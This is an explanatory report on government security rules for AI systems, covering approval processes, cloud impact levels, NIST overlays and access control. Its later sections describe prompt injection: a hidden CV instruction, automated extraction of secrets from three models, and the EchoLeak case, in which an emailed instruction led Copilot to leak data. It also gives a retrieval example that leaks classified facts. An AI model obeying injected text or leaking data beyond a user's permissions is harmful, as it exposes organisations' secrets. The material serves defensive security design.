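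Most agencies rent their AI from a cloud provider, so the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies. An independent assessor checks the provider's service against a low, moderate or high baseline drawn from NIST's control catalogue. Once one agency has authorized the service, others can reuse the evidence, and the 2022 law behind the programme requires them to presume that evidence is adequate. Each agency still authorizes its own use. In 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing conversational AI services for federal workers. FedRAMP approval covers only the security of cloud services that handle unclassified information.

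Civilian rules specific to AI security are still being developed. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said in October 2026 that a council of agency security chiefs had set up a working group on governing AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*.

### The United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence issued *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in November 2024. The first part of this Joint Service Publication, an internal rulebook, is a directive that staff across the ministry and the armed forces must follow. It implements the ministry's five ethical principles, one of which requires AI to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks alongside safety and legal ones. The directive therefore gives the British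 AI principles an internal force that, according to Czyz, the American tenets lack.

A separate policy, Secure by Design, sets the detailed security requirements. Since 2023 the ministry has used it to move away from accreditation, in which a security specialist approved a system at a fixed point. Project owners are now responsible for the security risk and must manage it throughout the system's life.

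For the wider economy, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles range from staff awareness and secure design to the disposal of data and models. The government took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published a technical specification based on it in April 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should") and gives different duties to developers, system operators and those who control the data. Adoption is voluntary, but a ministry can make compliance a contract requirement for its suppliers.

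### NATO, the EU and Australia

NATO's 2021 AI strategy, which the allies revised in July 2024, is a political commitment among governments. The revision calls for a network of testing facilities across the alliance, but national authorities still decide what they field. NATO's binding rules are older and concern classified information. Any system that handles this information needs security accreditation, whether or not it contains AI.

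The EU's AI Act binds companies as well as governments. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must have defences against poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to fool the model, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. High-risk uses include many government ones, such as border control, policing and decisions on public benefits. Under the act, most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

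The EU AI Act does not apply to AI placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes it. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, if an army's drone classifier later goes to the border police, the police use falls under the act, and someone has to show that the system meets Article 15. The EU's general cybersecurity directive also excludes public bodies that work in defence or national security. Security rules for a French or German military AI system therefore come from the national government, together with NATO's rules where they apply.

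Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* requires civilian agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements on how they use AI. A second version, in effect since December 2025, adds impact assessments and a register of uses. The policy excludes the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, but both must still follow the government's protective security rules and the *Information Security Manual* of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The manual closely follows the American Risk Management Framework, including by having an authorising officer decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In February 2025 Australia also banned DeepSeek from government systems. The best-known defence document on AI ethics is *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), a non-binding technical report by the department's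 scientists.

### How the rules compare

| Instrument | Systems covered | What it requires on security | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA (US, 2014) | All federal systems, including those contractors run | Protection in proportion to risk; yearly evaluation | Binding |
| Section 1512 (US, 2025) | DoD AI systems and models | A department-wide AI security policy | Binding on the department; no public policy text identified |
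| NSPM-11 (US, 2026) | AI in defence, intelligence and other national security work | Testing, supplier limits and baseline practices | Binding on agencies; main products not public |
| NSPM-12 (US, 2026) | All national security systems | NIST standards as a minimum; CNSS directives | Binding |
| M-25-21 (US, 2025) | AI outside national security systems | Testing and monitoring of high-impact uses | Binding, with waivers |
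| FedRAMP (US) | Cloud services holding unclassified federal information | Independent assessment against a NIST baseline | Binding on agencies |
| JSP 936 (UK, 2024) | Ministry of Defence AI | Reliable, robust and secure systems | Binding inside the ministry |
| UK code and EN 304 223 (2025–26) | AI systems generally | 13 principles across the life cycle | Voluntary unless in a contract |
| NATO AI strategy (2021, revised 2024) | Allied and NATO AI | Security testing and certification encouraged | Political commitment |
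| EU AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | High-risk AI, except exclusively military, defence or national security uses | Resistance to named kinds of attack | Binding; start date subject to postponement |
| Information Security Manual (Australia) | Government systems, including defence | Controls and an official's authorisation | Binding through protective security rules |
| Policy on responsible AI use (Australia, 2025 version) | Civilian agencies' AI | No separate controls; relies on general security rules | Binding on most agencies |

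The attacks each law lists reflect when lawmakers wrote it. Article 15, drafted mostly before chatbots became common, covers poisoning and deceptive inputs, which are old problems for image classifiers. Section 1512 names prompt injection and jailbreaks, which matter most for language models. A ministry that buys both kinds of system needs defences against both sets of attacks, whichever law applies to it.

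A bigger difference is that the EU places duties directly on the company that sells a high-risk system, while American rules mostly bind the agency, which must then pass them on through its contracts. A supplier can therefore break EU law before any agency has bought its product. The American approach lets the DoD demand more than a general law would, but it depends on contracting officers knowing what to ask for and suppliers agreeing to it.

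Countries also differ in who is accountable for the final decision. In the United States and Australia, a named official accepts the risk and authorizes the system, so an investigator can identify who approved it. Under the British defence approach, the project's owners make that judgment throughout the life of the project. This suits a model that changes every few months, but it puts more trust in people whose main job is to deliver the system.

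## How does an AI system get security approval, and is the process too slow?

An AI system goes through all seven steps of the US Risk Management Framework (RMF): prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. The model inside it goes through a shorter process, which merges with the RMF just before an official decides whether to authorize the system.

Suppose an intelligence unit receives thousands of aerial photographs a day and has too few analysts to look at them all. It wants a model to pick out the photographs showing vehicles so that analysts can start with those. The photographs are Secret, so the model will run on a server in the unit's own building. The steps below follow the Department of Defense's tailoring guide, which includes on-premises servers as one of its standard cases.

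### Rating the system and choosing its controls

The unit first works out what information the system will hold, where the photographs come from, who can copy them, where the labels go and when staff delete both. The Department of Defense also wants staff to consider aggregation, the risk that many pieces of information reveal more together than they do separately. An index of every vehicle the unit spotted in a year would show an enemy which places the unit watches and which it ignores, even if no single photograph did.

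In the categorize step, staff rate confidentiality, integrity and availability as low (a loss would do limited harm), moderate (serious harm) or high (severe or catastrophic harm). Military systems keep the three ratings separate, while civilian agencies apply the highest of them to the whole system. The ratings for the photograph sorter might look like this:

| Aim | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
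| Confidentiality | High | The photographs and the index would show an enemy what the unit can see and where it looks |
| Integrity | Moderate | An altered model could hide vehicles, but analysts still check a sample of the photographs it rejects |
| Availability | Low | If the server fails, analysts go back to sorting by hand |

If the air force used the same model to mark targets for a drone, the integrity rating would probably rise to high.

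The three ratings point to a baseline of controls in the CNSS instruction. Staff then look for controls that matter especially for AI. The Department of Defense suggests these in an appendix with tables for four stages of a system's life: design, development, use and monitoring. Six of the controls would do the following work here:

| Control | What it does for the photograph sorter | Stage where the guide lists it |
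|---|---|---|
| SR-4(3), validation as genuine | Staff confirm that the model and training photographs they received are the ones the supplier sent | Design |
| SA-11(1), code review | A tool reads the model's code without running it and looks for flaws, such as a hidden command that copies files | Development |
| SI-7, integrity checks | Software recalculates the hash of the weights file and alerts staff if it has changed | Development |
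| AU-6, log review | Staff read the records of who loaded, changed or queried the model, and report anything odd | Development |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Tools watch for intruders and for unusual queries or outputs | Development and use |
| CM-2(3), retention of previous configurations | Staff keep the last approved version so that they can return to it | Development and use |

The appendix also lists the threats at each stage, which the department took from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains. Matching threats to controls is harder than the tables' titles suggest. For systems in use, the department lists 23 threats, from copying a model through repeated queries to gaining physical access, beside one paragraph of general advice. It lists the controls separately, so a security officer worried about a particular threat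 has to work out which controls would stop it.

The tables also have gaps. SI-7 and AU-6 appear in the development table but not in the one for systems in use. Someone who relied on the second table alone could put the photograph sorter into service and never check its weights again, which is the kind of lapse the intruder in the drone example needed. The ordinary CNSS baseline should normally supply both controls, and the department describes its tables as a starting point, but a busy office could easily mistake the second table for a complete list.

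### The separate check of the model

The server follows the full RMF. The lighter assessment of the model is called Assess Only, and the department uses it for any technology that is part of a system and not a system in its own right. For the photograph sorter, the work would run roughly as follows:

1. The data scientists train the model in a development environment that already has its own authorization.
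2. Security staff scan the code, the software libraries and the model files for tampering and for publicly catalogued flaws.
3. They obtain a software bill of materials, a list of every component in the package, so that they can tell at once whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.
4. The team hardens the model, which means fixing what the scans found and removing software it does not need.
5. The data scientists test its accuracy again on photographs it has not seen.
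6. The team assembles the evidence, including the model's source, its training history, the scan and test results and a record of changes.
7. A security control assessor reviews the combined file for the server and the model and passes it to the authorizing official.

The scans can find known flaws and altered files, although a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. The department offers its staff scanning tools made for AI, but in 2025 it judged that these did not yet replace the ordinary scanners on the server.

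The model can inherit some security controls from the infrastructure layer instead of having its own version of each one. The server room's locks, the login system and the encrypted disks protect the weights file as they protect everything else on the machine. Inheritance saves a lot of duplicate work, and the Department of Defense points out that it also lets the people building the model see the server's known vulnerabilities and judge how much protection they are getting. Gaps in the server's controls affect the model too, so if nobody has reviewed the server's logs since spring, the model's logs have gone unreviewed as well. Inherited controls also don't protect against faults that were already in the training photographs.

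### Findings, retests and the official's decision

Suppose the scan of the server finds a critical flaw in the library that opens image files. The administrators install a corrected version, and the data scientists retest the model, as the department requires after such repairs. The sorter used to find 940 of 1,000 test photographs that showed vehicles, but now it finds 900 because the new library resizes pictures slightly differently. The team retrains the model on photographs processed by the new library, gets back to 940 and scans everything again. The one-line software update has taken perhaps two weeks, but if the team had skipped the retest, the unit would have missed 40 more vehicles in every thousand without knowing it.

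A second scan finds a serious flaw in the driver for the graphics processor, and the supplier expects to release a fix in three months. Under department policy, the authorizing official can either refuse to authorize the system or authorize it and justify the decision in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), a dated repair plan that records the flaw and the remaining risk. Here the plan might name the administrator responsible, set a deadline two weeks after the supplier's release, and bar all other programs from the server until then.

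The official would want to know how an attacker could reach the driver. The flaw is probably tolerable for three months on a locked server with 12 users, but refusing approval would make more sense if the server accepts files from outside the unit. The Department of Defense weighs a system's maturity, mission and ratings as well as its vulnerabilities.

After authorization, the server gets regular scans and at least one review of its controls each year. Whenever the unit adds a new model, staff scan for vulnerabilities and check the code again.

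### Boundaries and reuse

Each authorization covers everything inside the system's boundary, which here means the server, its storage and the model. The archive that supplies the photographs is outside the boundary and is another official's responsibility. To connect the two, the Department of Defense requires an interconnection security agreement, which describes what passes between the systems and who has authority over it. One reason for the agreement is that a program opening thousands of classified files at three in the morning looks like theft, so the people who defend the network need to know in advance that it is the photograph sorter.

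Another command may later want the same sorter. Under reciprocity, its authorizing official can reuse the first unit's file instead of repeating the tests, after checking that the evidence fits the new use. Evidence about the server's locks and logins will probably transfer well, but evidence about the model may not. If the first unit trained and tested the model on desert photographs and the second watches ports, the figure of 940 in 1,000 is weak evidence of how well it will do there.

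The guide does not cover zero trust, the practice of checking every request as if an intruder were already on the network, because the department considers it necessary for all systems. It also does not explain how to adapt the controls to different classification levels. Systems that hold compartmented intelligence must follow existing rules. The guide lists "injection attacks" in general but does not name prompt injection or discuss AI agents.

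The most important omission is a standard for how much evidence is enough. The department concedes that there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to which security criteria are sufficient for a model. It also expects its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and system owners to decide how often staff should check a model's performance and how far it may fall before someone acts. Two careful officials could therefore review the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. This makes reciprocity harder, because one official cannot assume that another applied the same standard.

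### Cloud impact levels and GenAI.mil

If the unit rented computing power instead of buying a server, the question would be which cloud services may hold its photographs. The DoD sorts cloud services by impact level (IL):

- **IL2** covers public information. A cloud service with a FedRAMP authorization, the civilian approval, qualifies through reciprocity.
- **IL4** covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive and needs safeguards but is not classified. The service must meet extra controls that the DoD adds to FedRAMP's.
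- **IL5** covers more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems.
- **IL6** covers information classified up to Secret, so the photograph sorter would need it.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network, can issue a provisional authorization for a cloud service. When a unit wants to use the service, its authorizing official builds on the provisional authorization to authorize the unit's own use. As on the local server, the model gets a separate Assess Only check.

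The best-known service at IL5 is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in a memo of 9 December 2025 (Arroyo, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, 2025). It launched with Google's Gemini. The Department of War (the DoD's secondary title) said in its launch statement that all the tools on the platform were certified for CUI and IL5, "making them secure for operational use".

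The certification determines where sensitive text may go, but staff still face limits on what they may type. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that Navy guidance permits controlled unclassified information (CUI) on the platform but forbids personally identifiable information and protected health information.

GenAI.mil also gives a rough idea of how long approval takes. By April 2026 the department had announced plans to add models from OpenAI and xAI (Nextgov/FCW, *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026). It arrived on 31 August, together with xAI's Grok, after "months of security testing" (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT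 today*, Defense One, 2026). A former defence official told Defense One that preparing such models involves tests by DISA and the NSA.

At least four months passed between announcement and launch, and the launch came about eight weeks later than OpenAI had forecast. Contracts and engineering also take time, so the security review may account for only part of the wait. But Google's newest model joined the platform in April, while the two new suppliers were still waiting. This is consistent with approval taking much longer for a new supplier and its hosting than for another model from an existing supplier, though commercial reasons could also explain the difference.

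### NIST's overlays and its Cyber AI Profile

The DoD's tables are one attempt to adapt general controls to AI. NIST is working on another, in the form of overlays, for all agencies and for companies. An overlay is a ready-made adjustment of the standard controls for one class of systems. It can select controls, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves to each organisation, such as how often to scan.

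NIST began the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It adopted the name Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026, following the executive order on terminology, as NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* records. There are five use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes in more detail:

- generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
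- predictive AI, which classifies, forecasts or recommends
- a single AI agent
- several AI agents working together
- the developers of AI systems

The photograph sorter is predictive AI, the only use case for which NIST has published sample content. The annotated outline for that overlay, NIST (2026), covers 11 controls and lists 48 more candidates. For vulnerability scanning, it proposes scans at deployment, after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk. Under the quality metrics control, organisations should not deploy a model that misses their own targets. That would fill a gap in the DoD's guidance, which gives security staff no such threshold.

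The outline assumes that a system is rated moderate and already meets the matching baseline, and NIST has asked for comments on this assumption. An office with a highly confidential system would have to add controls itself.

NIST first planned to release a public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, according to its project notice. In its January outline, it moved the target to April to June 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible, expected the predictive overlay that summer and the one for agents by early autumn, as Washington Technology reported in *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In early December 2026, the newest overlay text on the project's page was still the January outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources.

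NIST built the overlays around its 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning, but the list of attacks has since changed. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft with the same title that concentrates on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. Pillitteri acknowledged that standards cannot keep pace with AI. NIST therefore publishes drafts one at a time and improves them as it goes, but that only helps once a draft exists.

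The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) is broader and less technical. It applies to AI the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of what an organisation's security programme should achieve. It covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The outcomes are grouped under the framework's six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and each has a priority from 1 to 3 in each area, as Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains. An agency's security chief could use the profile to decide what to work on first, then turn to an overlay for the controls.

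The profile is also unfinished. The preliminary draft appeared on 16 December 2025, and NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026. Pillitteri expected the next version in the summer. In mid-November, NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". Agencies approving AI systems in 2026 have therefore had to adapt the general control catalogue themselves or borrow the DoD's guide.

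### The 30-day target

The DoD has decided to speed up its adoption of AI. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange for staff to have the latest models "within 30 days of public release" and made speed of delivery a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The strategy lists authorizations to operate among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with testing and certification, data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any non-statutory requirement.

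It is unclear how far that power extends to security requirements. The board cannot waive FISMA, which is an act of Congress, but many of the RMF's detailed steps come from department policy and seem easier to waive. For example, the board might be able to drop a particular test for the photograph sorter, but not the duty to protect the system.

The best argument for the target is that delay also does harm. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no figures, but the photograph sorter can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose 1,000 of each day's photographs show vehicles, and the approved model misses 60 of them while a new version misses 40. During a 30-day review of the new version, the unit would miss 600 more vehicles than if it had switched immediately. Now suppose the new version might have a hidden fault that would conceal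 400 vehicles a day for 30 days before anyone noticed, or 12,000 in all. On these numbers, the review is worth the delay only if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the new version has such a fault and the review catches it.

Supporters can point to time savings. Military Times reported that the department told Congress in May 2026 that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks. The work traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. This is the department's own account, and it includes no measure of the order's quality. But even if the true saving were half as large, a few months' delay in getting such a tool would waste a lot of staff time. Delay also tempts staff to paste work into unapproved public chatbots.

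In its outline for predictive AI, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour and introduce bias or reduce accuracy. A new model is a much bigger change, so the old test results no longer apply and there is a case for reviewing the system again. The DoD's list for systems in use omits the impact analysis that NIST recommends at every stage.

A target counted from the day of public release also gives the department the model when outsiders know least about it. Users and researchers find many weaknesses in the first weeks after release. An enemy can buy access to the public version on the first day and start practising attacks on it.

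The strongest argument on this side is that if the release date sets the decision date, a security problem found on day 28 puts pressure on the official who decides whether to accept the risk. An investigator can then learn less from that official's signature than before.

Much of the disagreement is about the 5 per cent. Nobody appears to have published how often reviews of new models find a fault serious enough to stop a deployment, and without that number neither side can show that it is right. The answer would surely differ by system, but the strategy applies one deadline to all of them. A month's delay or a bad answer does little harm when a chatbot is drafting leave notices, but either does a lot of harm when a system is ranking incoming aircraft.

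### When models change faster than approvals

A hypothetical agency rents a language model from a cloud provider. The provider releases a new version every 45 days and withdraws each version 90 days after its release. One agency team reviews the versions in order and takes 60 days for each.

| Version | Released | Review starts | Approved | Withdrawn | Days in approved use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
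| 1 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 |
| 2 | Day 45 | Day 60 | Day 120 | Day 135 | 15 |
| 3 | Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 180 | Day 180 | 0 |

Staff have no approved model between days 90 and 120, and the third version is approved on the day it is withdrawn. Each review is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the agency without a model, which is why officials turn to waivers.

The DoD's separation of the model from the infrastructure layer is a better solution. Suppose checking the provider's hosting took 40 of the 60 days and checking the model took 20. The first version still takes 60 days. The second needs only the model check, so the team approves it on day 80, ten days before the first version is withdrawn. The third, released on day 90, is approved on day 110. From then on, the agency meets the 30-day target with ten days to spare, without skipping any tests.

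Then the fourth version, released on day 135, turns out to have a serious flaw that takes 14 days to fix and retest. The team approves it on day 169, four days past the target. The delay doesn't affect staff, because the third version stays available until day 180. But an official more concerned with meeting the target might approve the fourth version before the flaw is fixed.

The example depends on two things that an agency may not control. The official must agree that a new model does not change the system's risk enough to need a new authorization, and the provider must keep the old version running throughout the overlap. A unit that holds the weights on its own server can keep running the old version for as long as it likes.

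### Remedies and what they have achieved

The department announced its main reform before it set the target. On 24 September 2025 the Department of War (2025) introduced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which it presented as the successor to an RMF "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes". The construct has five phases:

1. **Design:** engineers build security into the system's architecture.
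2. **Build:** they carry out the design, up to the point where the system has a first working capability.
3. **Test:** staff validate the system and test it under stress before full operation.
4. **Onboard:** they switch on automated monitoring as the system goes into service.
5. **Operations:** dashboards and alerts show threats as they appear.

Ten principles accompany the phases, including automation, training, reciprocity and a focus on the most important controls. The unit with the photograph sorter would still rate the system, scan it and test the model, but software would gather more of the evidence and do so constantly instead of once a year. The tailoring guide is ten weeks older than the construct and follows the RMF's steps, so an office approving an AI system has to work out how the two correspond.

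The claim that the construct is faster is plausible, because automation removes waiting and copying. But the department's announcement gave no approval times for either the old process or the new one, and more than a year later no measured comparison appears to be public.

Continuous authorization, one of the construct's principles, predates the construct. An official approves a team's way of working, rather than a system as it stands, as in an ordinary authorization. The team can then release updates without a new signature each time. A 2022 memorandum requires such a team to monitor its controls constantly, actively defend the system against attacks, and use an approved method of building software with security tests at each stage. The British Ministry of Defence has moved in a similar direction by dropping accreditation at a fixed point.

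This looks like the right form of approval for a model that changes every 45 days, but it is hard to decide which changes the team may make alone. Engineers can inspect the altered lines of code in ordinary software, but a new set of weights differs everywhere and nobody can read the difference, so the team has to rely on the new model's test results. As of July 2025, the Department of Defense had not defined the criteria for AI systems and listed this as future work.

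Reciprocity has the clearest record, based on one shared platform. A Navy memorandum of January 2026 made GenAI.mil mandatory for generative AI with CUI and required commands to move to it by 30 April, so separate offices no longer had to seek approval for their own chatbots. By the end of August, the platform had more than 1.7 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Months of testing are far easier to justify for an approval that serves so many people than for one that serves 12 analysts, but a mistake in the shared approval also affects every user.

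None of these reforms shortens the review of how a new model behaves, but a team can shorten it by writing its tests before the model comes out. The photograph unit could keep 1,000 labelled photographs on the server, set a rule that no version may go into service if it finds fewer than 940 of the vehicles in them, and run the test on the first day. An official could then spend the rest of the month on whatever the test had not covered.

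## Who and what may reach the model, its documents and its tools?

An authorization to operate depends on assumptions about who can log in to a system, which files it can open and which programs it can start, and access control keeps those assumptions true. Governments had used access control for decades before language models arrived, but they designed most of the rules for a person who asks for a particular file. An AI assistant opens files on someone else's behalf and combines their contents into new text, and it isn't always clear which rule covers the result.

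### The rules that came before AI

The United States classifies national security information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure could do, and clears people to the same levels. A cleared person must also need the information for their job, and some of the most sensitive material is kept in compartments open only to people on a list.

In 1973 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, two researchers at MITRE, worked out for the US Air Force how a computer could enforce this. In their model, every file and every user's session carries a label, made up of a level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set contains all of the other's compartments. Secret with compartments A and B dominates Secret with A, for example, but Top Secret with no compartments does not. The Bell–LaPadula model has two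 main rules:

- **No reading up:** a session can read a file only if the session's label dominates the file's.
- **No writing down:** a session can write to a file only if the file's label dominates the session's.

The ban on writing down, which stops users from writing to a lower classification level than the one they are logged in at, protects against software that has been tampered with. Most generals know what belongs in an unclassified memo, but a program that a general runs has the general's access. If somebody has tampered with it, it could copy Top Secret files into an unclassified one without the general noticing. Under the ban, the general logs in at a lower level to write the memo, and the program cannot open the secrets during that session. The same risk applies to an AI assistant, which runs with somebody's access and does most of its work where its user can't see it.

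Bell–LaPadula protects only confidentiality. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model reverses its two rules to protect integrity, so a trusted program may not read untrusted material and an untrusted program may not write to trusted files. Few organisations enforce Biba's rules strictly, because almost all useful work involves reading untrusted material.

Most offices also need finer distinctions than security levels. Role-based access attaches permissions to a job, so any supply officer can approve fuel orders. Attribute-based access grants or denies each request based on facts about the user, the file, the device and the circumstances. For example, a Dutch liaison officer might be able to open files marked as releasable to NATO from a ministry laptop until her posting ends. This is much more precise, but someone has to attach the right attributes to millions of files.

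Zero trust checks each request, whereas older networks checked people at the edge and trusted them once inside. In the design that NIST described in 2020, one part of the system decides whether to allow a request, using the user's identity, the state of the device and recent behaviour, and another opens or blocks the connection. In its 2022 strategy, the DoD told its components to reach a "target level" of zero trust by the end of fiscal 2027. These checks limit how far an intruder can get with one stolen password, but they help much less when a legitimate AI assistant, working for a legitimate user, does something that nobody asked for.

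### An analyst, an assistant and five files

An analyst at a naval headquarters has a Secret clearance but no access to compartmented information. She asks an AI assistant when a particular foreign harbour receives weapons. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software ranks indexed files by how well they match her question and passes the top three to the model.

| Rank | File | Label | May she read it? |
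|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intercepted calls between harbour staff | Top Secret | No |
| 2 | Shipping timetable | Secret | Yes |
| 3 | Report from an informant on the docks | Secret, in a compartment | No |
| 4 | Aerial photographs of the quay | Secret | Yes |
| 5 | Public guide to the port | Unclassified | Yes |

If the search runs under the assistant's own service account, which can open everything in the index, the model receives files 1, 2 and 3. It answers that crates arrive on Thursday nights and that a crane driver has confirmed it. The analyst learns a Top Secret fact and the informant's occupation without opening a file. The log records no unauthorised access, because the assistant had permission to read all three files. In Bell–LaPadula terms, the assistant read at Top Secret and wrote to a Secret screen.

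If the search runs under the analyst's permissions, the software drops files 1 and 3 before it ranks anything, and the model receives files 2, 4 and 5. Its output is that the timetable shows a freighter every Thursday, that the photographs show covered lorries, and that nothing confirms the cargo. This answer about the harbour is worse than one that also used files 1 and 3, but it draws only on files she is allowed to read.

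In practice, the informant's report is more likely to be the problem, because separate networks keep most Top Secret files away from Secret users. The report is classified at the level she is cleared for but restricted to a shorter list of readers, so a system that checks only levels would let her read it.

The software has to remove the files a user may not see before it ranks the rest. If it picks the best three files first and then removes the forbidden ones, it may have only one left to answer from, even when other permitted files would have helped. A user could also learn which subjects have hidden files by noticing which questions get thin answers.

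A model that has read a file can't be relied on to keep it from the user, even if developers tell it what to withhold. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers embedded secrets in material given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used an automated attacker to extract them. With the models' default safety settings on, the attacker obtained every secret from all three, and it took no more than ten rounds with the first two.

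Searching with the user's permissions can still expose files the user should not see. Indexes usually hold a copy of each file's permissions, which goes out of date. If the index refreshes at midnight, someone who loses access to a file at nine in the morning can still get answers from it all day, unless the software rechecks permissions with the original archive. Permissions are also often looser than anyone intended. A folder that everyone in the building can open does little harm while nobody knows it is there, but an assistant will find it in seconds.

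The assistant's answer also needs a label showing who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a rule for this: only people who may read all the sources may read a text derived from them. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dana another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. This rule would stop a colonel from having the assistant summarise Top Secret intercepts in an email to staff cleared only to Secret. Checking the colonel's own permissions would not prevent this, because the colonel may read the intercepts.

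The rule does not address aggregation, the risk that the photograph sorter's index raised. Five Secret files might together reveal something Top Secret, and everyone on all five lists could read the result. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether users may see the result, but offer no answer. Their project also excludes retrieval-augmented generation, so it does not cover the analyst's harbour search.

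### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Even when the user is allowed to read every file in the prompt, somebody hostile may have hidden instructions in one of them. This attack, called prompt injection, works because developers put their own instructions and outside text into a single prompt, then treat the model's answer as though a firm boundary separated the two. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's NCSC gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. An intelligence unit is more exposed than a recruiter because its job includes reading documents written by hostile people.

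Databases used to have what looks like the same weakness. Programmers built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a web form, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

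The fix for SQL injection works because a database engine handles commands and stored text differently. A language model instead predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions or mark outside text with tags, and David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder. But they add the idea of a boundary between instructions and other text to a technology that has none, so he thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

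He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them. Designers should therefore assume that this will sometimes work and use ordinary code to limit the damage. He quotes a rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so an assistant that handles strangers' emails gets no tools that a stranger should not have. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

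SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few sites had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave of breaches if organisations now build language models into everything without designing for prompt injection.

His argument applies to current language models, and someone may yet design one that keeps two channels apart. It also covers only the model itself, so a system can still enforce a boundary with software outside the model.

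### The Copilot case

In 2025 the firm Aim Security found a serious flaw of this kind, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) analyses several flaws, including EchoLeak. In the attack, an outsider sends an employee an email containing an instruction. Copilot reads the email along with the organisation's own files and follows the instruction. It then gathers data from beyond the email and puts it into an outgoing request that the outsider can observe. The employee does not have to click on anything.

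Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and reported no known use against customers. Researchers showed that they could exploit it under controlled conditions, but nobody has shown that an attacker did.

Copilot searches with its user's permissions, as the analyst's assistant should, but this did not prevent the leak because the employee was entitled to read the files. Their contents then left by a route that an outsider could watch. The ban on writing down, which means passing information to a lower security level, exists to prevent this.

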